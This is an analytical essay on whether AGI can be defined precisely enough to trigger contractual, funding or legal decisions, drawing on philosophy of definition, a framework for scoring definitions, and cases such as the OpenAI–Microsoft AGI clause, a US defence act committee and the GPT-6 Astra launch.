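# Can AGI be defined precisely enough for organisations to base decisions on it?

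## What an organisation needs from a definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that would match or exceed people across most or all cognitive tasks. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which does one kind of job, such as playing chess or recognising speech. Several companies that build large AI models name AGI as their goal. The term also appears in government strategies and at least one major commercial partnership, although there is no agreed test for AGI.

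The term "AGI" spread through a book title. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a volume with Cassio Pennachin on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, and in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* he recalls emailing friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book came out under that name in 2005. Goertzel learned a few years later that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. Goertzel himself sees flaws in the term, writing that no real system will ever be totally general and that, outside abstract mathematics, nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is.

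The meaning of AGI has also changed. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the term caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and who wanted machines that could do everything a person can. When robots kept failing at physical tasks such as doing laundry and turning doorknobs, common definitions dropped those tasks, and AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a later narrowing to most of the "economically valuable" tasks a person could do at that computer. Two companies that signed an agreement about AGI in 2005 might therefore have found, twenty years later, that the same wording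 set a different standard.

That matters because organisations have tied decisions to the word, or might. A company may agree that a partner's rights to its technology end when AGI arrives, as OpenAI did with some of Microsoft's exclusive rights. A funder may hold money back until then. A bank or a ministry may want to know when it can let an AI system make decisions that its staff now make. A developer may commit itself to extra safeguards once its models reach a certain point, and an employer may want to know when to start planning. In each case AGI serves as a trigger, a stated condition that obliges or permits someone to act once it is met. The consequences of error differ a great deal. If a planning office starts too early, it wastes some time in meetings. If a company ends a licence too early, it can expect a lawsuit, and if a developer adds safeguards too late, third parties may be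 harmed.

### From a word to a test

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is precise enough for a mission statement, since recruits and donors learn roughly what the company is after and little harm follows if they interpret it differently. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged such differences in a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American: "You and I will probably not agree on the month or even the year". But two companies whose licence ends on the day AGI is achieved have to agree on when that happens, so they need an operational definition that states the test, its conditions and the result that counts as AGI.

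The idea goes back to Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke at those pressures, so he had to invent new ones, and he began to wonder what "pressure" meant where no gauge worked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), his answer in 1927 was that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations by which we measure it. His main example was length. We measure a football pitch with a ruler, the distance to the moon by timing a light signal, and the distance to a faraway star through a long chain of inference. Bridgman considered these strictly different concepts that each deserved its own name, but he allowed a single name, for convenience, where the methods gave the same numbers in the range they shared.

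AGI does not meet even that lenient condition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares the best-known families of definition and finds that they classify the same systems differently. By Bridgman's standard, "AGI" is therefore several concepts with one name.

Philosophers now mostly regard Bridgman's doctrine as too extreme, and one of their objections also applies to contracts. If the test is the concept, nobody can ask whether the test is a good one. The signatories of an AGI clause will certainly ask that when a system passes the agreed test but cannot do the work they had in mind. An operational definition determines when the clause takes effect, but the parties still have to debate, before they sign, whether the test measures anything they care about. The philosopher Carl Hempel also objected that a new concept for every instrument would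 break science into unmanageable fragments. This seems to be a bigger problem for physics than for contract law, since a contract has to work for only one purpose.

Rudolf Carnap gave a gentler account of this move from vague to exact, which he called explication. It replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one that stays close enough to the old use, proves fruitful, and is as simple as those aims allow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the planets as an example. Discoveries of Pluto-like bodies had left astronomers unsure what to call them, and in 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that requires a planet to orbit the Sun, have enough mass to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto no longer qualified, which left eight planets. The union had a members' assembly that could adopt a definition for the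 profession, but there is no such assembly for AGI.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap held that a concept needs explication only where it is too inexact for the purpose at hand, and that one concept can have several explications for different purposes. So OpenAI could leave its charter vague while its lawyers drafted something exact, and an insurer and a safety team could define AGI differently without either being wrong. Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. That is a serious objection in philosophy, but someone drafting a definition for an organisation changes the subject on purpose. The danger is in keeping the old name, because outsiders will still understand it in the old sense. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) reserves "explication"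 for theoretical work and distinguishes it from making a concept more exact for purely practical reasons, which is closer to what a drafter does.

### Whether the argument can end

Some scholars doubt that any definition will win general agreement, however carefully it is drafted. In most disputes over how to use a word, people agree on what it means. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gives the example of two people who disagree over whether an artist painted a picture in oils or in tempera, but agree on what painting in oils is. For other concepts, people don't agree on the meaning. Gallie called a concept essentially contested when its proper use inevitably involves endless disputes about what that use is. He thought such disputes were genuine, sustained by respectable arguments and evidence even though no argument settles them.

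Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, take a similar view of AGI. They argue that people disagree about what intelligence is because their political, social and ethical values conflict, which makes the lack of consensus inherent to the subject. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, and claims only that "intelligence" meets some of Gallie's conditions. It is a term of praise, it has many components, and rival camps each use the dispute in their own favour. It remains an open question whether those camps share an exemplar, as Gallie's account requires. Gallie's thesis is itself a weak basis for the argument, since scholars have read it differently, which Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, attributes to its obscurity.

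Aguilera Briones therefore predicts that more evidence about what AI systems can do will not by itself end the argument. That seems right for systems with mixed results. It is less obviously right for a system that passed every rival test, since the camps would then have much less to disagree about. Organisations, though, have to decide before any system produces such clear results.

Organisations can also agree on a test for AGI before philosophers agree on what the term means. *When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) includes an accreditation body's attempts to define "competence" among the disputes that rarely converge. Professions still examine people, using a syllabus and a pass mark that candidates can read in advance. An agreed test binds those who accept it, for the purpose they accept it for, even while the wider dispute continues. However, they can't assume that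 everyone else means the same thing by the term. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". Legislators therefore have to choose one definition.

### The parts of a usable definition

Aguilera Briones points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. An organisation that wants to use the phrase as a working trigger has to specify eight things: the unit of achievement, the comparison class, the task set, the threshold for success, the test conditions, the rule for combining scores, the certifier and the procedure for revision.

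The unit of achievement is what a definition measures, such as test scores, paid work done or skills learned. The term "human-level" can appear in two definitions even though one measures output on tasks and the other measures how efficiently a system learns new ones. A system with a lot of stored knowledge could do very well on the first measure and badly on the second.

The definition must also specify a comparison class, the people or standard against which the system is measured. The median adult, the well-educated adult, the expert in the field and the whole of humanity give four different thresholds, and the choice can make a claim meaningless. In most countries the median adult cannot read Portuguese, so software could translate Portuguese contracts better than the median adult and still translate them badly.

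The task set is the collection of tasks a system must pass, and when the tasks are chosen matters as much as which ones are chosen. If a developer picks them after building the system, it can leave out whatever the system fails. Even careful proposals tend not to list the tasks. Google DeepMind researchers published a scale of AGI levels in 2023 but, according to Scientific American, did not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to establish the human baseline. Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author, called the choice of tasks "an active area of research". That is a fair position for a scientist, but an organisation deciding whether to end a licence needs a settled list.

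A success bar states the score or reliability that counts as a pass. Without one, "can draft contracts" could describe a system that drafts a sound contract six times in ten or one that does so 999 times in a thousand, and only the second could work unsupervised.

Test conditions cover time, money, the number of attempts and the harness, meaning the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Cost alone can determine whether a result meets a definition. In results announced in December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 did far better than its predecessors on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test flexible reasoning. The model cost about $30 per puzzle in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one, according to Science News. Under a definition without a cost limit, both would count as the same achievement, though an employer would hardly treat them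 that way. Test conditions also include how the model was prepared. The same model answered more than a quarter of the questions on a very hard mathematics test, but OpenAI had funded the test's development and had access to the dataset while building the model, which may explain part of the score.

The certifier is the person or body with authority to declare that a system has met the criterion. If no certifier is named, in practice the developer will announce the result, and the developer usually gains or loses by it. A certifier with a stake in the result may still be right, but the other party has no way of telling, so an outside panel or a right of appeal is worth paying for.

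The definition also needs rules for revision. Tests become less useful as developers train on them or as scores bunch at the top, so the parties need to state who may replace a test and that the new version applies only to future results. Even a well-run revision can make scores hard to compare. ARC-AGI's creators replaced its first version publicly and explained why, but the second was so much harder that a score on one is a poor guide to a score on the other, as Aguilera Briones notes. A contract that named "ARC-AGI" without a version number would have left unclear which test applied.

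### One set of scores, several verdicts

The rule for combining scores, which seems the most technical of the eight parts, can reverse the outcome even when the system stays the same. An invented example shows how.

Suppose the parties have agreed on ten groups of tasks and scaled each one so that the median adult scores 100. A system scores 120 on eight groups and 30 on the other two. Researchers call this mix of strong and weak performance an uneven profile.

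| Rule for combining scores | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level on average | (8 × 120 + 2 × 30) ÷ 10 = 102 | Pass |
| Human-level on most groups | 8 groups of 10 | Pass |
| Human-level on every group | 8 groups of 10 | Fail |
| Average, with no credit above 100 | (8 × 100 + 2 × 30) ÷ 10 = 86 | Fail |
| Average, weak groups count double | (8 × 120 + 4 × 30) ÷ 12 = 90 | Fail |

All five rules are reasonable readings of "matches people across cognitive tasks". The pass on the average is also fragile, because it holds only while each weak group counts less than about 1.14 times as much as a strong one. Editing the task set could be enough to overturn it. If one of the two weak groups were split into two, with a score of 30 on each half, the average over eleven groups would fall to about 95.

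Averages can also rank systems oddly. A second system that scores 101 on all ten groups has a lower average than the first, 101 against 102, but passes under every rule in the table. Which system a buyer should prefer depends on the intended use. If the first system's weak groups were, say, remembering last week's instructions and noticing its own mistakes, a bank would be rash to let it make loan decisions. A labour ministry might reasonably start planning based on its scores in the other eight groups. A developer worried about misuse might not care about the average at all, because a score of 120 in one group could be dangerous regardless of the other nine scores.

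The first three rules agree about a system that scores 120 on everything and about one that scores 30 on everything. They disagree only about systems with uneven scores, and a single published figure hides the unevenness. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, complained to Science News that many developers give one accuracy value per benchmark and no breakdown of which questions their model got wrong.

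### A framework for comparing definitions

The paper by Aguilera Briones, a postdoctoral researcher at the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, proposes a procedure for judging definitions by their fitness for use. The procedure, DAF-AGI (Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI), takes somebody else's definition and returns a profile of its strengths and gaps.

The procedure depends on what the definition is for, and Aguilera Briones distinguishes four functions. Adjudication means that independent and competent evaluators can settle whether a given system has met the definition, in a way that interested parties cannot easily manipulate. Coordination requires only a shared vocabulary, so the definition can be vague. A definition used for forecasting should support calibrated predictions, which favours quantities with a measurable trend. Risk-gating means triggering protective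 action early, even if this causes false alarms that would be unacceptable in adjudication.

Most of the decisions described earlier fit this scheme. Ending a right and releasing money call for adjudication, safeguards call for risk-gating, planning calls for forecasting, and a mission statement calls for coordination. Delegation fits badly, because a bank that wants to hand over loan decisions to an AI system needs to know how the system performs on those decisions under the bank's own conditions. A verdict on general intelligence would be of little use to the bank, even if everyone accepted it. A definition that serves one function well can also serve another poorly. For example, a trigger strict enough to hold up in court will probably be met too late to protect anybody.

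Aguilera Briones chose adjudication as the function to score for, on the ground that contractual rights, regulatory triggers and the allocation of capital depend on yes-or-no verdicts. Each definition gets a mark of high, partial or low on five criteria:

- Operationalizability: whether the definition yields a test with a result that others could reproduce. A definition that nothing could fail gets a low mark.
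- Generality: whether it demands breadth across different domains, fixed in advance, or transfer to conditions the system was not prepared for.
- Explicitness on autonomy: whether it says if a system must set its own goals, or if answering prompts is enough. Either position earns a high mark, and silence earns a low one.
- Reference standard: whether it names the comparison class, or another standard, precisely enough to test.
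- Procedural stability: whether the same rule gives comparable results over time, with dated revisions that apply only to later results.

The eight parts above correspond only roughly to these criteria. For instance, the rule for combining scores falls under the first criterion, and test conditions have no criterion of their own. This omission looks like a weakness, because cost and tools can change a result substantially.

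A governance audit accompanies the marks and records who wrote the definition, what interests depend on the verdict, who certifies, whether outsiders can verify or appeal, who may revise the rule, and what they must disclose when they do. The audit is not scored, and Aguilera Briones refuses to add up the five marks either, because a single total would hide the disagreements the exercise is meant to expose. On Aguilera Briones's account, an author's financial interest does not make a definition false, but it does bear on whether others should accept the definition as a public standard.

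Aguilera Briones then sorts prominent definitions into five families by their unit of achievement and scores one representative of each.

| Family, by what it counts | Test | Generality | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic substitution for workers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Position on a scale of levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
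| Profile of mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency at learning new tasks | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

No family rates high on stability, the last column, which may matter most to anyone signing a long contract. *Unsocial Intelligence* represents a sixth position, which deliberately sets no threshold, so most of the criteria do not apply to it.

Aguilera Briones shows how the families of definitions differ in practice by applying them to the typical claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the systems could qualify as AGI only under the performance family, and only if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. They ranked lower on the scale of levels and did not qualify under the two families with the strictest tests. Under the economic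 family, the claim could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing workers on a broad scale. A defender of the claim can reply that the strictest tests are absurdly demanding, since a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do should not also have to solve contrived puzzles. Aguilera Briones grants the reply some force and treats it as an argument about which definition ought to govern, which people should have openly. The specific results will become outdated as systems improve.

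Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, drew the boundaries between families, wrote the criteria and gave the marks. The performance family scores worst, but its representative is a composite that Aguilera Briones assembled from common phrasings, so some of its vagueness may come from the assembly. Nobody has yet checked whether independent raters would give the same marks, or tried the method on definitions that someone else picked, and no institution is known to have adopted it. Aguilera Briones acknowledges these limits, calls the result a plausibility argument, and discloses a professional interest in seeing the approach adopted. The main finding, that no family rates high on every criterion, is more secure than the individual marks, because even the two strongest families would each need two marks raised to do so. The scoring rules are public, so a company with a draft AGI clause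 could test their reliability on a small scale by having two lawyers and two engineers score the draft separately and comparing their marks.

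## Contracts, laws and announcements that used the word AGI

For almost seven years, parts of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft depended on whether AGI had arrived. The two companies reportedly agreed on a test based on profits, later added a panel of outside experts, and in April 2026 dropped the condition. The contract is not public, but *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the announcements and press reports that describe it.

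### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work". It does not specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, but at first no payment depended on the distinction.

That changed in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and supplied computing infrastructure in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology, as The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* recounts. That July, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. A term from a mission statement now set the limit of a licence. Willison summarises the clause as voiding Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived.

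Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and observers saw this as possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights. Declaring AGI would have released OpenAI's most valuable technology from Microsoft's licence. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by then and reportedly worried about a premature declaration. OpenAI could benefit from that worry without declaring AGI, because in any negotiation it could offer not to raise the question.

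The vague wording probably helped both sides a little, because Microsoft would have struggled to prove in court that a declaration of AGI was false, and OpenAI to prove that it was true. Willison quotes a 2023 scenario by the columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI's board hands its investors a cheque for their capped return and leaves them with no legal recourse. Real investors with billions at stake would have sued, and a judge would have had to interpret "most economically valuable work" without help from the people who drafted the contract.

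In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft apparently agreed on a firmer, financial condition for AGI. The news site The Information reported the undisclosed agreement in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under the agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which was about $100 billion.

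The figure makes more sense as a repayment term than as a description of intelligence, since a company could earn that much from a popular product that nobody would call AGI. OpenAI's early investors had accepted a cap on their returns, and the condition let Microsoft keep its rights until the technology could generate enough to pay out up to that cap. An impressive demonstration could therefore no longer end the licence. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* argued that this left OpenAI more tied to Microsoft than Microsoft was to OpenAI, because OpenAI could not seek offers from the few other companies able to meet its computing needs.

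Even a financial threshold can be disputed. The reported condition was the ability to generate profits, not their receipt, so OpenAI could have presented a forecast and Microsoft could have replied that a forecast proves nothing. They might also have disagreed about how many years of profit to count, or whether to deduct the cost of training the next model. OpenAI would have gained from a generous reading on each point, and Microsoft from a strict one. Still, accountants know how to argue about such questions, whereas nobody has a comparable way to argue about the charter's wording.

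*OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that the charter's wording stayed in place throughout, so the profit test did not replace it. OpenAI therefore used one meaning of AGI with the public and, if the reports are right, a different one with its largest investor.

### A panel of experts as certifier

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and rewrote the terms of its partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft (2025) put its stake at roughly 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion. Under the new terms, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it.

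Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI, and until then its cloud service, Azure, would remain the only place where outside developers could connect their software to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI would also have stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue at AGI. However, Fortune reports that Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any models that reached AGI.

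The partners had already reduced how much Microsoft stood to lose from a decision that AGI had been reached. Under the old clause, such a decision could have cut Microsoft off from the technology. Under the new one, Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity and some income. Its 27 per cent stake in OpenAI would have offset part of the lost income. For every dollar that OpenAI no longer had to pay, the stake would in principle have gained about 27 cents in value, leaving Microsoft about 73 cents worse off. Microsoft therefore still had a reason to hope for the opposite decision from the one that would benefit OpenAI.

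Under the announced terms, the panel had the final say on any declaration of AGI by OpenAI and could block a premature one, but it had no stated power to begin a case on its own. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a news article about the deal, welcomed the idea of outside experts and asked who would choose them. The answer depends partly on what the experts would have to judge, since someone who can audit a profit forecast may know nothing about testing reasoning, and vice versa. A joint statement by the companies in February 2026 confirmed that the contract defined AGI and that the definition had not changed, but did not give the definition.

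Financial markets have a working example of such a panel. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a named company or government fails to meet its debts. Many such contracts can depend on the same borrower, and buyers and sellers have opposite interests in whether a late payment or a debt restructuring counts as a "credit event". Since 2009 the industry has put that question to Determinations Committees, whose rulings apply to all the standard contracts. The voting members come from banks that deal in swaps and investment firms that trade them. They need a supermajority to find that a credit event has occurred, and if they cannot agree, the question can go to outside reviewers.

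These members are hardly disinterested, because their firms may hold the contracts they rule on. The industry deals with this by including different kinds of firm and requiring more than a simple majority. OpenAI and Microsoft instead promised independent members, but that promise means little until both parties know who appoints the members, who pays them and what happens if they disagree.

The committees also have an easier task, because they apply published definitions to events that leave records, such as a missed payment, and can look at earlier rulings. As far as the public record shows, the AGI panel never had to rule. It would have had no earlier cases, an unpublished definition, and two companies waiting for a ruling that could be worth billions. Experts can decide whether the facts meet a definition, but if the definition is vague, they will probably disagree about AGI just as other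 people do.

### The condition disappears

The new terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April contain no reference to AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. Microsoft no longer pays a share of its own revenue to OpenAI, and OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud provider.

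Willison and the news site The Verge both concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was dead. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also told reporters that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

These terms don't require anyone to certify a machine's abilities. The partners can still argue about how much revenue OpenAI has earned and whether its payments have reached the cap, but those are questions for auditors. Neither company gains from a finding that AGI has or has not arrived. Microsoft gave up its exclusivity in return for payments that a declaration of AGI can no longer end early, while OpenAI got a cap on the total and the freedom to sell elsewhere.

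The announcement does not prove that AGI cannot be defined well enough for a contract. OpenAI said it wanted simplicity and predictability, and it had commercial reasons to loosen its ties to Microsoft however AGI was defined. But the partners could have kept the panel and renegotiated everything else. After years of working with the term, they chose two dates, a percentage and a cap instead, which suggests they no longer thought the AGI condition was worth the trouble.

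### Amazon's hidden condition

Two months earlier, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. GeekWire found in regulatory filings that $15 billion was due by the end of March. Amazon may buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time, but it must buy them if OpenAI goes public or a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurs. Amazon has five business days to buy the shares after a Mandatory Funding Event, the definition of which is blacked out in the public version of the filing.

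The Verge and other outlets speculated that the hidden event was the arrival of AGI. GeekWire took a remark by Sam Altman as a sign that it was not: "We’re not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". But Altman was talking about deals that stop, whereas the hidden event would start a payment, which weakens the evidence. Until somebody publishes the missing text, we cannot tell whether the Amazon deal has an AGI trigger.

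A definition that outsiders cannot read may still be clear to the two companies that signed it, and it will need to be. Amazon can buy the shares at any time, so the obligation only matters if Amazon would rather not buy them. In that case OpenAI would want the $35 billion, Amazon would have a strong incentive to say that the event had not occurred, and the five-day deadline would leave little time to discuss it.

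The other terms limit the harm such a dispute could do. The commitment expires on 31 December 2028 if neither event has occurred by then, or earlier if a separate collaboration agreement between the companies ends. Damages cannot exceed the unpaid amount, although either company may ask a court to make the other meet its obligations. An organisation that insists on using AGI as a trigger could copy the expiry date and the cap on damages without settling any argument about intelligence.

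### A lawsuit that ended on a deadline

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, did not produce a definition of AGI, though courts sometimes supply a meaning that the parties to a contract left out. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a shared plan for OpenAI to remain a non-profit that guided AI for the good of humanity. His claims included breach of charitable trust, and he asked the court to award damages to OpenAI's charitable arm and remove Altman from the board.

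AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury in Oakland found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for filing his claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict on 18 May and dismissed them. Because the claims were late, she had no need to decide what OpenAI's founders meant by AGI, so the ruling gives no guidance to anyone who has the word in a contract.

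### A law that orders planning for AGI

The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July, would have required the Secretary of Defense to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". It defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific tasks. An earlier version of the annual defence act contained the same definition, according to Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026).

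The definition is close to common usage, but it would have been hard to use. "Potential" is the hardest word to apply. A model that fails most of a test today might pass after more training or with better tools, and the bill gives no way to decide whether it already has the potential. The table below compares three published or reported wordings against the eight things a working trigger needs.

| What a trigger must fix | OpenAI's charter | Reported profit test | S. 2604 |
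|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of achievement | Economically valuable work | Profits | Cognitive tasks |
| Comparison class | "Humans" | Not needed | "Human intelligence" |
| Task set | "Most" work, no list | Not needed | "Most" tasks, no list |
| Success bar | Outperform people | About $100 billion | "Potential" to match or exceed people |
| Test conditions | High autonomy, otherwise open | Not reported | Open |
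| Rule for combining scores | Open | A total | Open |
| Certifier | None named | OpenAI | None named |
| Procedure for revision | None | Not reported | None |

The profit test settles the most, largely because it avoids measuring ability at all.

Congress then passed the defence act for fiscal 2026 without the definition. Section 1535, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), renames the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. AGI appears in four of the committee's six duties, but the section defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem".

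For this purpose the gap does little harm. The committee has to write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, "including" ones that "approach or achieve" AGI. AGI is an example of what the committee should consider, so its members can start work without deciding where AGI begins. They also have to follow the forecast path of the technologies that could lead to AGI, assess what adversaries are pursuing, and plan how people could override advanced systems. The legal deadlines are set by the calendar, so they do not depend on when anyone thinks AGI will arrive or whether it already has. The Pentagon had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026, its members must meet at least once every three months, and their report is due by 31 January 2027.

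Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material as of 30 June 2026 showing whether the Pentagon had established the committee or whether the committee had met. This does not prove that the Pentagon missed the deadline, since the law does not require it to announce either step. Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Secretary of Defense in March asking for a briefing on the plans within 60 days.

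Basumallik and colleagues worry more about the committee's resources than about terminology, and a precise definition of AGI would not fix the problems they describe. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and its senior members may hand the work to subordinates with less authority. Depending on when it starts, the committee may meet only three or four times before its report is due. After that deadline, it has nothing more to deliver in the eleven months before it expires at the end of 2027.

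Another section of the same act shows that Congress does define its terms when someone has to apply them. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to assess all its "major" AI systems by January 2028. The definition covers systems with at least 500 users a year in the department and leaves out those used only for research or testing. These criteria are easy to check, but as Basumallik and colleagues point out, some of the most powerful systems may have few users, so this clear definition could exclude the systems that most need assessing.

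### The "AGI era" of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about four months after its contract with Microsoft stopped depending on AGI. Brockman ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He had told them that people might later see this period, and perhaps this model, as the time when AGI arrived. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

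OpenAI did not formally declare Astra to be AGI, although many listeners probably came away with that impression. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company's launch materials made no such claim. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was officially declaring it, described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to reporting quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

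Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was less careful and said that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, so Huang has an interest in the model's success. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* points out that he had already said in March that AGI had been achieved. If a payment had depended on Huang's opinion, it would have been unclear which of the two dates applied.

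OpenAI's charter is the obvious standard for judging its president's claim that the "AGI era" has arrived, but the published results do not show whether Astra meets it. Business Standard lists scores of 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, 59.3 per cent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating whole workflows. Astra clearly does a good deal of work by itself, but the charter requires a system to outperform people, and these scores alone do not show how people would have done. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* found that the launch materials also left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks. The omission proves nothing about Astra either way, as Tech Trenches concedes, but GDPval is the test closest to the charter's wording.

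A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which lists a conference and a journal among its activities, assessed Astra in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, so it compared Astra's published results with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed over the years. It concluded that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

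The candidate tests have little in common. To pass Alan Turing's Imitation Game, a machine must converse like a person. To pass the Lovelace Test, it must create something that its designers cannot explain through its design. Others include the Nilsson Employment Test, the Wozniak Coffee Test, and tests that use games, robots and driving. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Their proposal at least sets a pass mark, and Marcus referred to it in his reply to Huang.

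Many of these tests have no result for Astra. The society could offer only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, and it says that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions. The comparison does not refute Brockman, since a missing result is not a failed test, but it does show that his statement would settle little in a contract. Two parties who each chose a different test from the list could disagree about Astra, or find that neither test had a result.

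The society also raises a problem that a drafter could easily miss. A clause that refers to "OpenAI's AI" might lead to a different verdict from one that refers to a single model. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had generated the proof and that it had then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Outside experts had not finished checking the proof. If the proof holds up, it is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but it does not show that Astra could have found it.

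A model's score can also depend heavily on its harness, the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar game-like environments, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the test's organisers did not regard even a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

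### When a loose term is good enough

Brockman answered complaints of this kind in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, saying that OpenAI had originally expected a point in time that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn’t played out like that at all". If AGI arrives gradually, any exact date will be somewhat arbitrary, which is a problem for a contract but not for a mission statement.

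A loose term can also get people to start planning. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, an essay for educators, Bauschard (2026) compares Brockman's statement to a claim that the smartphone era has begun, which could be true before phones had all their present features. Bauschard does not think that Astra has been shown to be AGI, and calls it "proto-AGI". He argues that schools should change anyway, because a system can make their assumptions obsolete long before every philosopher accepts it as AGI. His advice would be the same if philosophers later decided that Astra was AGI, and so would most of what Congress asked of the Pentagon.

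Siegler is more cynical. He thinks AGI has become a marketing term and that Brockman, OpenAI's president, had nothing to lose by using it. The timing gives him some support. If Brockman had made the same remarks while the panel clause was in force, Microsoft's lawyers would surely have asked whether they amounted to a declaration. Once the contract was amended, he could make the claim without putting a contractual payment in question. According to Tech Trenches, the welcome to the AGI era came 129 days after the amendment. That does not show that the amendment led to it, since OpenAI also had a much stronger model to talk about by September.

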